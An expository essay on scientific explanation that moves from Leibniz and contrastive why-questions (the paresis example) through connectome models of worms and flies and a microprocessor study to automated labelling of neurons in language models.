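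But the assayer may know the marks themselves only confusedly. He can feel that a lump is heavy and see that it is yellow without being able to say what heaviness or yellowness consists in. His knowledge of gold is then distinct but inadequate. It becomes adequate only when he knows every ingredient of that knowledge distinctly, with nothing left to analyze. Leibniz doesn't know whether people ever achieve this, though he thinks knowledge of numbers comes close. Four is three and one, three is two and one, and two is one and one, so the analysis soon reaches units.

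For Leibniz, then, someone can distinguish a thing without having analyzed it completely, as the assayer does. But anyone who completed the analysis could also distinguish the thing, because adequate knowledge is a kind of distinct knowledge. The analysis breaks a notion into simpler notions rather than listing physical parts. A list of the atoms in a gold bar, for example, would not by itself explain what heaviness is.

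Analysis must eventually reach notions that can't be broken down into simpler ones. According to the dream theory in the *Theaetetus*, such elements are unknowable. Leibniz thinks people can know them distinctly, because a simple notion is its own mark and people understand it through itself. In long analyses, people rely on words or symbols whose meaning they remember being able to explain. For example, they can think about a thousand-sided polygon without picturing a thousand equal sides.

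This shortcut can hide a contradiction, as in Leibniz's example of the fastest motion. Suppose a wheel turns with that motion, so that a nail on its rim moves as fast as anything can. A point at distance *r* from the centre of a wheel turning at rate *ω* moves at speed

*v* = *ωr*

Suppose a nail on the rim of a turning wheel has the fastest motion. If someone extends a spoke to twice the wheel's radius, its end moves twice as fast as the nail. So the nail's motion wasn't the fastest, and no motion could be. The words "fastest" and "motion" each make sense, and "the fastest motion" seems to describe exactly one thing, but nothing can fit that description.

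Leibniz distinguishes two kinds of definition. A nominal definition lists marks that suffice to distinguish a thing from others. A real definition also establishes that the thing is possible. For example, one could define a circle as the closed curve that encloses the most area for its length. That is true only of circles, but it doesn't show that such a curve is possible. One could also define a circle as the curve that one end of a line traces when the line turns about its other end. This definition gives a way to make a circle, and so shows that circles are possible. Leibniz thinks causal definitions like this are more useful than others.

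Experience can establish possibility too, since whatever exists is possible. An assayer who has held a piece of gold knows that gold is possible, even if he has not fully analysed any of its marks.

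## Two paresis patients and the explanation of a contrast

Leibniz's assayer can use marks to distinguish gold from every similar metal. Many why-questions call for another kind of distinction, because they are about two cases that look alike but turned out differently. For example, in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959), the philosopher Michael Scriven discussed a single patient with a disease called paresis, and later philosophers compared such a patient with someone who didn't have it.

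Paresis is a late complication of syphilis that damages the brain. Only people whose syphilis went untreated get it, and most of them never do. Suppose Smith has paresis. Jones doesn't, and he never had syphilis. Doe doesn't have paresis either, although his syphilis went untreated for as long as Smith's. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, but it doesn't explain why he rather than Doe has it, because Doe had syphilis too. The explanation depends on whom Smith is compared with, even though his medical history is the same in both cases.

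### Explaining what nobody could have predicted

Scriven was arguing against Carl Hempel, who held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws of nature and particular facts. Bas van Fraassen gives a simple example of such a derivation in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image* (1980). Someone puts two kilograms of copper at 60 °C into three kilograms of water at 20 °C, and both reach 22.5 °C. Copper takes a tenth as much heat as water to warm by one degree, and energy is conserved, so the heat that the copper loses equals the heat that the water gains:

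0.1 × 2 × (60 − *T*) = 1 × 3 × (*T* − 20)

Solving this gives *T* = 22.5. Anyone who had known the premises beforehand could have predicted the temperature, and Hempel thought this was true of every good explanation. If the laws were only statistical, he required the premises to make the event probable.

Smith's syphilis seems to explain his paresis, even though it didn't make paresis probable. A doctor who knew about the infection should still have predicted that Smith wouldn't develop paresis.

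Hempel replied that a necessary condition is not enough for an explanation. Nobody can win the Irish sweepstakes without a ticket, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why a man won. He thought such explanations tacitly rely on a further premise. For example, strong ultraviolet radiation gives only some people skin cancer, so if we explain a patient's cancer by the radiation, we also assume that the patient was sensitive to it. Our evidence for this may be the cancer itself. Hempel did not think this made the explanation circular, because an explanation doesn't have to prove that the event happened.

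In the paresis case, this would mean that Smith was susceptible and Doe wasn't. Susceptibility would distinguish them, but until somebody can detect it before the disease appears, citing it adds little to the fact that Smith fell ill and Doe didn't.

Van Fraassen thinks a doctor would answer Smith's question by mentioning the untreated syphilis. Calling this answer incomplete assumes that there are further factors to discover, and sometimes there may be none. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, so each atom has about one chance in 6.5 billion of decaying in any given year. If one does decay, physicists explain the decay by the structure of the uranium atom, even if nothing distinguished that atom from those that stayed intact.

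The ticket and the syphilis are more alike than Hempel's reply suggests. The ticket doesn't explain why the man won rather than another ticket holder, but it helps explain why he won rather than a neighbour who never bought one. Hempel's example sounds absurd and Scriven's reasonable because we compare the winner with other ticket holders but the patient with healthy people.

### What the patient is asking

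Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, built a theory around this dependence on the question. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as having three components:

*Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩

*P* is the topic, the statement that the questioner wants explained. *X* is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. *R* is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. For example, one can ask why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, or why he ate it rather than refusing it. Both questions have the same topic, but the fact that Eve offered him an apple answers only the first. The relevance relation can change too. If someone asks why blood circulates, one answer is that the heart pumps it, and another is that the tissues need oxygen.

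An answer is better, other things being equal, if it favours the topic over the alternatives. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a hundred has untreated syphilis and that a tenth of them get paresis. Before we see their records, Smith and Jones each have a 0.1 per cent chance of paresis. Smith's record shows untreated syphilis and Jones's doesn't, so Smith's chance rises to 10 per cent and Jones's falls to zero, which favours Smith over Jones. Doe also had untreated syphilis, so his chance rises to 10 per cent too, and the answer doesn't favour Smith over Doe. Even with syphilis, Smith was nine times as likely to escape paresis as to get it, but this no longer disqualifies the answer.

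An answer can even favour the topic while making it less probable. In van Fraassen's example, ten of a thousand possible outcomes, including the one that occurs, start with a 9.9 per cent chance each. New information lowers the chance of the actual outcome to 9 per cent, but lowers the chances of its nine close competitors far more. His figures for the competitors are too small for the total to reach 100 per cent, but if the other 999 outcomes share the remaining 91 per cent equally, the actual outcome is still about a hundred times as likely as any of them.

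Van Fraassen says little about what can serve as a relevance relation. He allows even witches' spells to count as relevant to a question, and leaves them to be rejected later, when the answers are evaluated. He is less confident in his account of that evaluation than in the rest of the theory. So he describes well what a questioner leaves open, but relies on accepted science to determine which answers are good.

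### Finding the difference

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton says that to answer a contrastive question, why *P* rather than *Q*, one must cite a cause of *P* that has no corresponding event in the history of not-*Q*. He calls this the Difference Condition. Let *P* be Smith's getting paresis and *Q* be Jones's getting it. Smith's syphilis caused his paresis, and Jones never had syphilis, so Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. It can't explain why Smith rather than Doe has paresis, because Doe also had syphilis.

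Lipton used the patients to argue against two simpler proposals. One was to explain why Smith got paresis and then show that his illness prevented Jones from getting it. That might work for a race that only one person can win, but Smith's illness did not protect Jones.

In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis had proposed explaining a contrast by citing a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative. For example, Lewis went to Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him, and that invitation would not have helped cause a trip to Oxford. His liking for places with good friends would have helped cause either trip, so it doesn't explain why he went to one rather than the other.

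Lewis's test gives the right result for his journey but not for the patients. Smith's syphilis would not have been a cause of Doe's paresis, since Doe had his own infection. The test therefore wrongly counts Smith's syphilis as explaining why Smith rather than Doe has paresis. Lipton points out that a similar problem arises for the journey if Oxford invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation still would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it no longer explains why Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford.

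Lipton's own condition resembles the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill recommended for discovering causes. If two cases share every possible cause except one, and the effect occurs only where that one is present, it is a cause. Ideally, Lipton says, we would compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy. We can't observe that world, so we compare him with Jones instead to learn how Smith's past would have differed if he had stayed healthy. The comparison holds fixed everything the two men had in common, even if nobody knows what all those things are.

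Lipton admits that his condition is too simple. It doesn't say what makes two events correspond, or what to do if two cases differ in several ways. It also fits badly when the relevant difference is something that protected the other person. In the 1920s, doctors used malarial fevers to treat paresis. Suppose that Doe once caught malaria and the fever held his disease back. We would naturally explain the contrast by citing Doe's malaria, but to satisfy Lipton's condition, we would have to count Smith's not having had malaria as a cause of his paresis.

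In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward thinks an explanation should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and in particular if someone had changed one factor without affecting the outcome in any other way. Such an explanation doesn't require a second patient. If a doctor had cured Smith's syphilis early, Smith would not have developed paresis. This helps explain his illness, but it doesn't identify anything a doctor could have changed to make Smith fare like Doe if his syphilis were left untreated.

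Interventions also help with a well-known problem for Hempel. Van Fraassen describes a flagpole 100 feet high whose shadow is 75 feet long. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate either length from the other, but the pole's height seems to explain the shadow's length and not the reverse. On Woodward's account, this is because raising the pole to 120 feet would lengthen the shadow to 90, whereas lengthening the shadow with a lamp would not change the pole's height.

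Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), proposes a test for which details of a causal story make a difference. We start with true statements about causes that together entail the event, then remove or generalise each one as far as possible without losing the entailment. If a car would have skidded on any tyre with less than a millimetre of tread, the explanation should include the fact that the tread was below a millimetre, but not that it was 0.6. For Smith, the test would probably discard the day of the week on which he caught syphilis. But the known facts don't entail his paresis, so we can't apply this form of the test until someone finds the missing cause. Strevens treats probabilistic explanations separately.

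### The whole causal history

Suppose we could find every missing cause. Lewis defines an event's causal history as the event itself and everything on which it depends, directly or through a chain of other events. His example is a car crash with an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, and the history goes back at least to the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lewis calls the whole truth about this history the "whole explanation", though he doubts anyone could ever know or convey so much.

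A complete causal history is much more than an inventory because it includes how the events depend on one another, and so much of what this reference calls organisation. Smith's would include the infection, the lack of treatment and anything that made him more vulnerable than Doe. It would contain, somewhere, the causes that explain every contrast about Smith.

But a reader couldn't tell from the history which cause answers which question. Under Lipton's condition, an answer also includes the absence of a corresponding event in another history, and Smith's history doesn't include what happened to Doe. Even someone with complete histories of both men would have to compare them and find a difference that mattered.

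Lipton illustrates the practical problem with a car that is belching black smoke. Its owner has a complete derivation of the smoke from laws and particular facts, but many of the causes it lists, such as the fuel supply, also make the car run normally. If the owner removes one of these, the smoke may stop only because the engine has stopped. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally would be much more useful.

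A derivation can also be complete by Hempel's standard and still omit the cause that explains a contrast. One could derive the rise of mercury in a thermometer from the temperature and the laws of expansion, assuming that the glass holds. The derivation explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel came close to this point without using contrasts. He describes a copper rod that lengthens while someone both heats and stretches it. We can derive that the rod lengthened from either the heating or the stretching alone, and each derivation completely explains why it lengthened, but neither explains why it lengthened by a particular amount. Suppose heating adds 0.85 millimetres and stretching adds 0.15. The stretching then explains why the rod grew by 1 millimetre rather than 0.85. Hempel concluded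 that we can't judge whether an explanation is complete until we know exactly what it is meant to explain.

### Why an explanation might not need to distinguish

Because causal histories are too large for anyone to give in full, Lewis instead thinks every actual explanation is partial, and any information about an event's causal history explains it to some extent. He compares such information to shipwrecked treasure scattered over the sea floor. A diver will never find all of it, but each coin is worth having and may be a clue to others.

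Even very weak information can count as explanatory. When a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue", Lewis thinks the doctor is at least denying that merchants sell an inert substance and secretly give patients a real sleeping drug. This contradicts a rival account but does not exclude it in the sense used here, because the doctor offers no evidence against it.

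For Lewis, a listener uses "rather than" to show which part of the causal history they want. A disorganised list of causes is a bad explanation, but it is still an explanation, just as bad information about Melbourne's trams is still information. This makes it rather easy to explain things, since even the birth of the driver's grandmother is explanatory information about the crash. Lewis accepts that it belongs to the causal history, though hardly anyone would want to hear about it. But he counts only information about causes as explanatory, and a list of a car's components that leaves out what any of them did gives very little information about why the car crashed.

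Chance gives Lewis a stronger argument against requiring a contrast. Suppose that, as with the uranium atom, it was pure chance that Smith got paresis when he might have escaped it. Then his past would have been the same if he had escaped it, so nobody can explain why he got paresis rather than escaping it. But his paresis still has causes, including syphilis, and we can cite them to answer a plain "why?". If explaining an event always required saying why it happened rather than not, no chance event could be explained.

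Another objection is that good explanations show what different things have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* attributes this unificationist view to Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher. Friedman argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. Kitcher emphasised deriving many conclusions with the same few patterns of argument. Newton's principles, for example, apply to the moon, the tides and the paths of projectiles. Someone who learns that the moon and a cannonball obey the same laws understands both better, even though they can't learn from those laws what distinguishes the two.

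Kitcher treats paresis as a leading example of a difficulty for the view that we explain things by deriving them, since we seem to explain something very unlikely. He writes only that we "allegedly" accept syphilis as the answer. The general rule that only untreated syphilis leads to paresis is more useful for Jones, who never had syphilis and so doesn't have paresis. The same argument covers everyone else who never had syphilis. It gives us one side of the contrast between Smith and Jones, but it shows only that Smith could get paresis.

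### One rule for both patients

The contrast between Smith and Jones depends on this kind of generality. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* calls it a contrast of parallels, because the alternatives have the same form for each man (getting paresis or not) and the same generalisation about syphilis explains both outcomes. Smith and Jones probably also differ in height, address and taste in music. We pick out the syphilis because of what doctors have learned from many other patients. Without that knowledge, we would have no reason to choose one difference over the others as the explanation.

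Lewis also allows for general explanation. To explain why struck matches light, one describes what their causal histories have in common, such as friction, heat and the release of oxygen. These common features don't explain why one match lit when the next one in the box didn't, perhaps because the second was damp.

So how general an explanation is and which contrast it explains are mostly separate questions. Removing detail to make an explanation cover more cases can stop it from explaining a contrast. "Untreated syphilis can lead to paresis" is true of both Smith and Doe, so it can't explain why their cases differ. But adding detail doesn't have to make an explanation less general. If researchers found that paresis developed only in patients with a particular inherited trait, they could combine the trait and the infection in a single rule. That rule would cover Smith, Jones and Doe, and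 it would explain both contrasts if Smith had the trait and Doe lacked it.

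## A microprocessor and a worm whose wiring is fully known

Doctors know too little about Smith's body to say why he rather than Doe developed paresis, and we might naturally hope that more data would tell them. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested a similar hope about brains in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied a 1970s computer chip, which engineers understand completely, with the methods neuroscientists use on animals.

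The chip is the MOS 6502. It and close variants ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the casings of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out from the pictures how 3,510 transistors connect. Each transistor is a switch that an electrical signal turns on or off. The group's simulation tracks every transistor and runs Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated these three games as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the two researchers studied only how the chip started each game.

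Engineers can explain how the chip does this. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out. The instruction may be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores of eight binary digits each. The adder works digit by digit. For 1 + 1 it outputs 0 and passes a 1 to the next digit, much as a person adding 5 and 5 on paper writes 0 and carries 1. The circuit for one digit consists of a few logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would lead towards this description.

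### Donkey Kong transistors

They began by damaging the chip, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. This stopped all three games for 1,560 of the transistors, two games for another 200, only one game for 186, and none for the remaining 1,565 or so.

The 186 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, though a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors. Suppose Donkey Kong adds two large numbers before it draws its first picture, while the other games add only small ones. Jamming a transistor that handles the adder's highest digit would then stop Donkey Kong alone. The jammed transistor would explain why Donkey Kong fails while Space Invaders still starts, but its role is to help add numbers. The experiment also provides little information about the 1,565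 transistors that seemed not to matter. Some may have been on anyway, and a game may need others only after the first picture.

Neuroscientists often ask what a neuron responds to, so Jonas and Kording measured how often each transistor switched on at different brightnesses of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at a certain brightness, but none of the five they gave as examples had any direct connection with the pixel's brightness. The two were probably correlated because both the switching and the brightness changed from one stage of the game to the next. A researcher could therefore describe accurately what these transistors respond to and still be wrong about what they do.

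Analyzing the wiring diagram gave somewhat better results. An algorithm grouped the transistors near three of the registers by their connections. One group stores digits, others mostly reverse signals, and one controls the flow of data between the registers and the rest of the chip. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so a biologist who took the groups for cell types would be mistaken. Knowing the groups also doesn't explain how the chip adds.

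Other methods produced results that look much like those from real brains. Averaging the activity in each region of the chip gave rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet treating them as independent failed badly for larger groups. Granger causality tests whether the past activity of one region improves predictions of another region beyond those based on that other region's past alone. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where results collect, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them doesn't reveal what the chip computes between two ticks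 of the clock.

Jonas and Kording admit that a brain is not a processor and that they used the methods naively. They think they would have learned more from damaging the chip if they could have chosen the code it ran, such as code that only did additions. They could also have searched for an adder if they had already suspected there was one. So their results don't rule out working out the chip by experiment, but they do count against the hope that more data would be enough, because Jonas and Kording had all the data there could be, including every connection and the state of every switch. The simulation predicts each of those states exactly, but people can run it without understanding the mechanism, just as they can run a downloaded language model.

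### Where the worm's wiring diagram falls short

The nematode *C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, which *A Complex Network-Based Approach for Detecting and Characterizing Power Neurons in Drosophila* gives as the date of the first reconstruction. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that a large gap remained in the nerve cord along the belly. It also says that wiring diagrams are probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient.

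Everyone knew what a transistor in the chip does with its input. The worm's wiring diagram shows where neurons touch, but often not whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured these effects directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. In 113 animals, they set off one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. This covered 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of those possible in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. In many directly connected pairs, the second neuron passed the opposite test, for reliably not responding.

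A neuron may also affect another by an indirect route, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network to find out what the anatomy predicts. They took connection strengths from the wiring diagram and guessed from gene activity which connections excite and which inhibit. They scored the predictions with the quantity

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is a measured response, *ŷ* the predicted one and *ȳ* the average of all measured responses. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so guessing the average each time would have been more accurate. The wiring was not useless, since a direct connection did make a response more likely, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones.

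Some of the mismatch came from wrong guesses about the connections. When Randi and colleagues adjusted the connections' strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding new ones, agreement improved but was still poor. Some signals don't travel along the wiring. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when it fired. RID releases neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any neuron with the right receptor. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, three types of neuron responded less to RID or not at all. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way.

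The worms were unusual, since Randi and colleagues immobilised them for the recordings and their strain crawls at no more than a fifth of the normal speed. The simulation also rests on assumptions that may be wrong. But even without the simulation, it is evident that RID influences neurons to which it has hardly any connection. So the worm's diagram, unlike the chip's, omits part of the animal's organisation.

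### What the fly models added to the wiring

Models of the fruit fly are the best evidence that a wiring diagram can explain a good deal. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain. To the wiring they added a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits others, and a single rule for how every neuron behaves:

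20 d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* + 52)

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, *t* is time in milliseconds and *g* is the neuron's input, which fades within a few milliseconds. Whenever an upstream neuron fires, *g* rises or falls by 0.275 for each synapse (point of contact) between the two. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and returns to −52. With these numbers, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same time to make a resting neuron fire. Shiu and colleagues set only the 0.275 themselves and took the other constants from earlier work.

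A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in all 100 runs. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one of 100. Of 164 predictions they could check against real flies, 91 per cent were correct.

That figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because many of its predictions were that nothing would happen. In one experiment, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, and activating 14 of those types made the flies lift the proboscis. Answering "no" for every type would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The model was right about 95 per cent of the time, and 10 of its 11 positive predictions were correct. Without this experiment, its overall accuracy was 84 per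 cent.

The model also correctly predicted an unexpected result. Other researchers had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low levels of salt. In the simulation these neurons suppressed the feeding response, and living flies then showed the same effect. The model's failures fit what Randi and colleagues found in the worm. For example, it failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides. Every neuron in the model is also silent at rest, so it can't reproduce cases where one neuron acts by quieting another that is normally active.

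Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the circuits a fly uses to see motion. They specified the wiring of 64 cell types and whether each connection excites or inhibits, but left 734 parameters to be learned, such as how quickly each cell type reacts. They trained 50 such networks by gradient descent to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity from flies. Together, the networks correctly predicted whether cells prefer light or dark for all 32 types where experiments had settled the answer. Untrained networks with random parameters also did well on light and dark, but did poorly on the direction of motion.

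Even the wiring and the task together allowed more than one mechanism. The cell type T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. It did so in some of the trained networks, but in others it preferred downward motion or no direction. The upward and downward networks performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316. They differed in two of the cell types that feed into T4c, which had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A recording from one of those two cell types in a living fly would rule out the wrong networks. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work for the more general point that one wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a few neurons can narrow them down.

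*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a fly wiring diagram that extends beyond the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) applies the model of Shiu and colleagues, with all its constants unchanged, to 172,433 neurons of the brain and cord.

Such models can also impress people for the wrong reasons. In 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced a complete copy of a fly's brain in a virtual body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, Eon had connected the model of Shiu and colleagues to an existing model of a fly's body. Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her team attached a simulation of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly and trained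 it to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Worms have no legs, so a virtual fly's lifelike walk is not evidence that the fly's own wiring produces it. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, conceded that its fly is "not a full blown copy".

Shuffling the connections in the feeding study provides the kind of control such a demonstration needs, because it keeps the neurons but removes the pattern of connection strengths. An equally clean control is harder to find for the motion networks. *FlyHack* (2026) compares them with other families of models, but notes that those models differ in more than wiring, such as in their training.

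### Entities, activities and organisation

Philosophers called mechanists hold that to explain a phenomenon is to describe the mechanism behind it. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to finishing conditions. For the fly's feeding response, the entities are neurons and muscles, and the activities are exciting, inhibiting and contracting. The organisation is which entities act on which others, and when, from the taste of sugar to the extension of the proboscis.

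By this definition, the 1986 diagram showed the worm's entities and some of their organisation but very little about their activities. Shiu and colleagues added activities to the fly's diagram, in a crude form, by giving each neuron a sign and a rule for firing. The chip is harder for the theory to handle. Jonas and Kording had all its entities, activities and organisation at the level of transistors, but they lacked the description in terms of registers and adders. Mechanists allow for this, since an adder can be a component of the processor with its own mechanism. But the definition doesn't specify which transistors to group together.

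William Wimsatt's *Aggregativity* (1997) gives four conditions that a property of a whole must meet to be a mere aggregate, unaffected by how the parts are organised. Swapping the parts around must leave the property unchanged, as must taking the whole apart and reassembling it. Adding or removing parts may change only its amount, and the parts must not help or hinder one another. The chip's mass is an aggregate, since it is the sum of the masses of its parts wherever they sit, but its ability to start Donkey Kong is not. Exchanging two identical transistors would do no harm if each took over the other's connections, but exchanging the connections themselves would probably stop the game from starting. Shuffling the fly's connection strengths was in effect an experiment of this kind. It kept the same set of strengths and changed only where they were, and the feeding response almost always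 disappeared.

A description of a mechanism must also leave out things that are merely near it. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposes that a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part, a criterion he calls mutual manipulability. The sugar-responsive neurons that Shiu and colleagues used to check their model meet this criterion, because activating them makes a fly extend its proboscis and feeding the fly sugar activates them. The chip's power supply doesn't meet it, because cutting it off stops every game but starting a game doesn't change the voltage it supplies.

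A so-called Donkey Kong transistor meets Craver's criterion if it also switches while the game starts. This result is correct, because the transistor is part of the mechanism that starts Donkey Kong. But it would be a mistake to infer that the transistor is specialised for that game, since the criterion tests only whether a part belongs to a mechanism and doesn't identify the part's role.

Critics have also questioned the half of the criterion that requires changing the behaviour to see what happens to the part. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can change a whole mechanism's behaviour as cleanly as Woodward's interventions require, because the behaviour consists of what the parts do, so changing it means changing some of them. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that such experiments change the mechanism's input, such as the sugar.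 On their account, a component is whatever lies on the causal path between input and output. The sugar-responsive neurons still count as components, and nobody has to intervene on the whole mechanism to show it.

### How much detail an explanation needs

Craver and David Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that adding details to a description of a mechanism improves an explanation only if the details are relevant, so a list of all 3,510 transistors need not explain more than a summary. They think relevance depends on the contrast being explained. To explain why the adder outputs 0 rather than 1 for the last digit of 1 + 1, we have to mention the two inputs and the gates that combine them. The colour of the chip's casing is irrelevant, and so is the state of a transistor in a different circuit. They do hold that an explanation gets better as it includes more of the relevant details.

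In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), Arnon Levy and William Bechtel emphasise what an explanation gains by leaving out detail. They discuss small patterns of connection that recur in gene networks. In one such pattern, A switches on B, and C switches on only when A and B are both active. Suppose B takes five minutes to build up. A two-minute burst of A then has no effect on C, while a twenty-minute burst switches C on after five minutes. When A stops, C stops at once. Short bursts would have no effect on C whether A, B and C were genes, neurons or transistors. Naming the molecules would not help explain this, and leaving them out makes clear that the explanation covers every system with the same connections.

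Craver and Kaplan can accept most of this, since the molecules make no difference to whether C ignores a short burst. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether an abstract pattern is a complete explanation or an outline that a researcher should eventually fill in. Jonas and Kording's idea of a satisfying account of the chip supports Levy and Bechtel, because it mentions registers and adders and largely ignores individual transistors. However, an engineer who had to repair one broken gate would want an account that included the transistors.

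Robert Batterman and Collin Rice go further in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). One of their examples is a computer model of a fluid in which particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to a few rules. Water has no grid, but the simulated fluid, averaged over many particles, flows through a pipe much as water does. Batterman and Rice argue that the explanation is a mathematical demonstration that most small-scale details make no difference to the large-scale flow, so that water and the model belong to the same class. They deny that the model explains the flow by sharing relevant features with water. Marc Lange replied in 2015 that their account may turn into the view they reject, because the members of the class seem to belong together because of features they share.

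Lange's objection seems right about why water flows as it does. But Batterman and Rice also ask why liquids made of quite different molecules all flow alike. A full description of the molecules in one liquid would not answer that question.

Researchers have to show separately for each system that details don't matter. The chip's games still run if a simple switch replaces the physics of each transistor, but jamming any one of 1,560 of those switches stops every game. Lappalainen and colleagues tested the point in the fly. T4 and T5 cells each come in four subtypes, one for each direction of motion. Giving the four T4 subtypes one set of constants and the four T5 subtypes another did not harm the model's predictions. But when they merged all 37 excitatory cell types into one, and the inhibitory types likewise, the predictions became about as poor as those of a network with random constants.

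## Labelling every neuron in a language model

A fly's neurons come in types, and the model of its visual system failed when researchers merged those types. An artificial network's neurons are more like the chip's transistors, since they usually all follow the same rule and differ only in their connections. Researchers trying to tell them apart often start by finding what each one responds to.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) labelled neurons by hand in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. After thousands of hours of study, they believed that a typical neuron was understandable. Their best evidence came from a family of curve detectors. When they generated images to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated a picture that excited the neuron, it gradually stopped firing and the detector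 for the next orientation took over. They also traced which neurons fed the detector and which used its output. They then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one.

A neuron called 4e:55 was more puzzling, because it fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues decided that these had nothing in common, because the images they generated to excite the neuron contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They called such neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and suggested superposition as the cause.

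Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider these separately.

### How OpenAI scored a label

Studying neurons by hand is too slow for a large language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore used one language model, GPT-4, to label all 307,200 neurons of an older one, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short label. It then had to predict from the label alone how strongly the neuron would fire at each word of ten excerpts. Five of these were excerpts in which the neuron fired most strongly, and five were random. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the actual ones *a*:

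*r* = Σ(*s* − *s̄*)(*a* − *ā*) / √(Σ(*s* − *s̄*)² × Σ(*a* − *ā*)²)

where *s̄* and *ā* are the averages. Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the words are "pizza", "the", "Wednesday" and "Thursday". GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10 and 10, but the neuron's activations are 0, 0, 8 and 0. The score is then 40 / √(100 × 48), or about 0.58. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the label explains, which is a third.

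More than a thousand labels scored at least 0.8. A score of roughly 0.7 means that a label explains about half the variation, and 5,203 neurons (1.7 per cent) had labels that met this lower standard.

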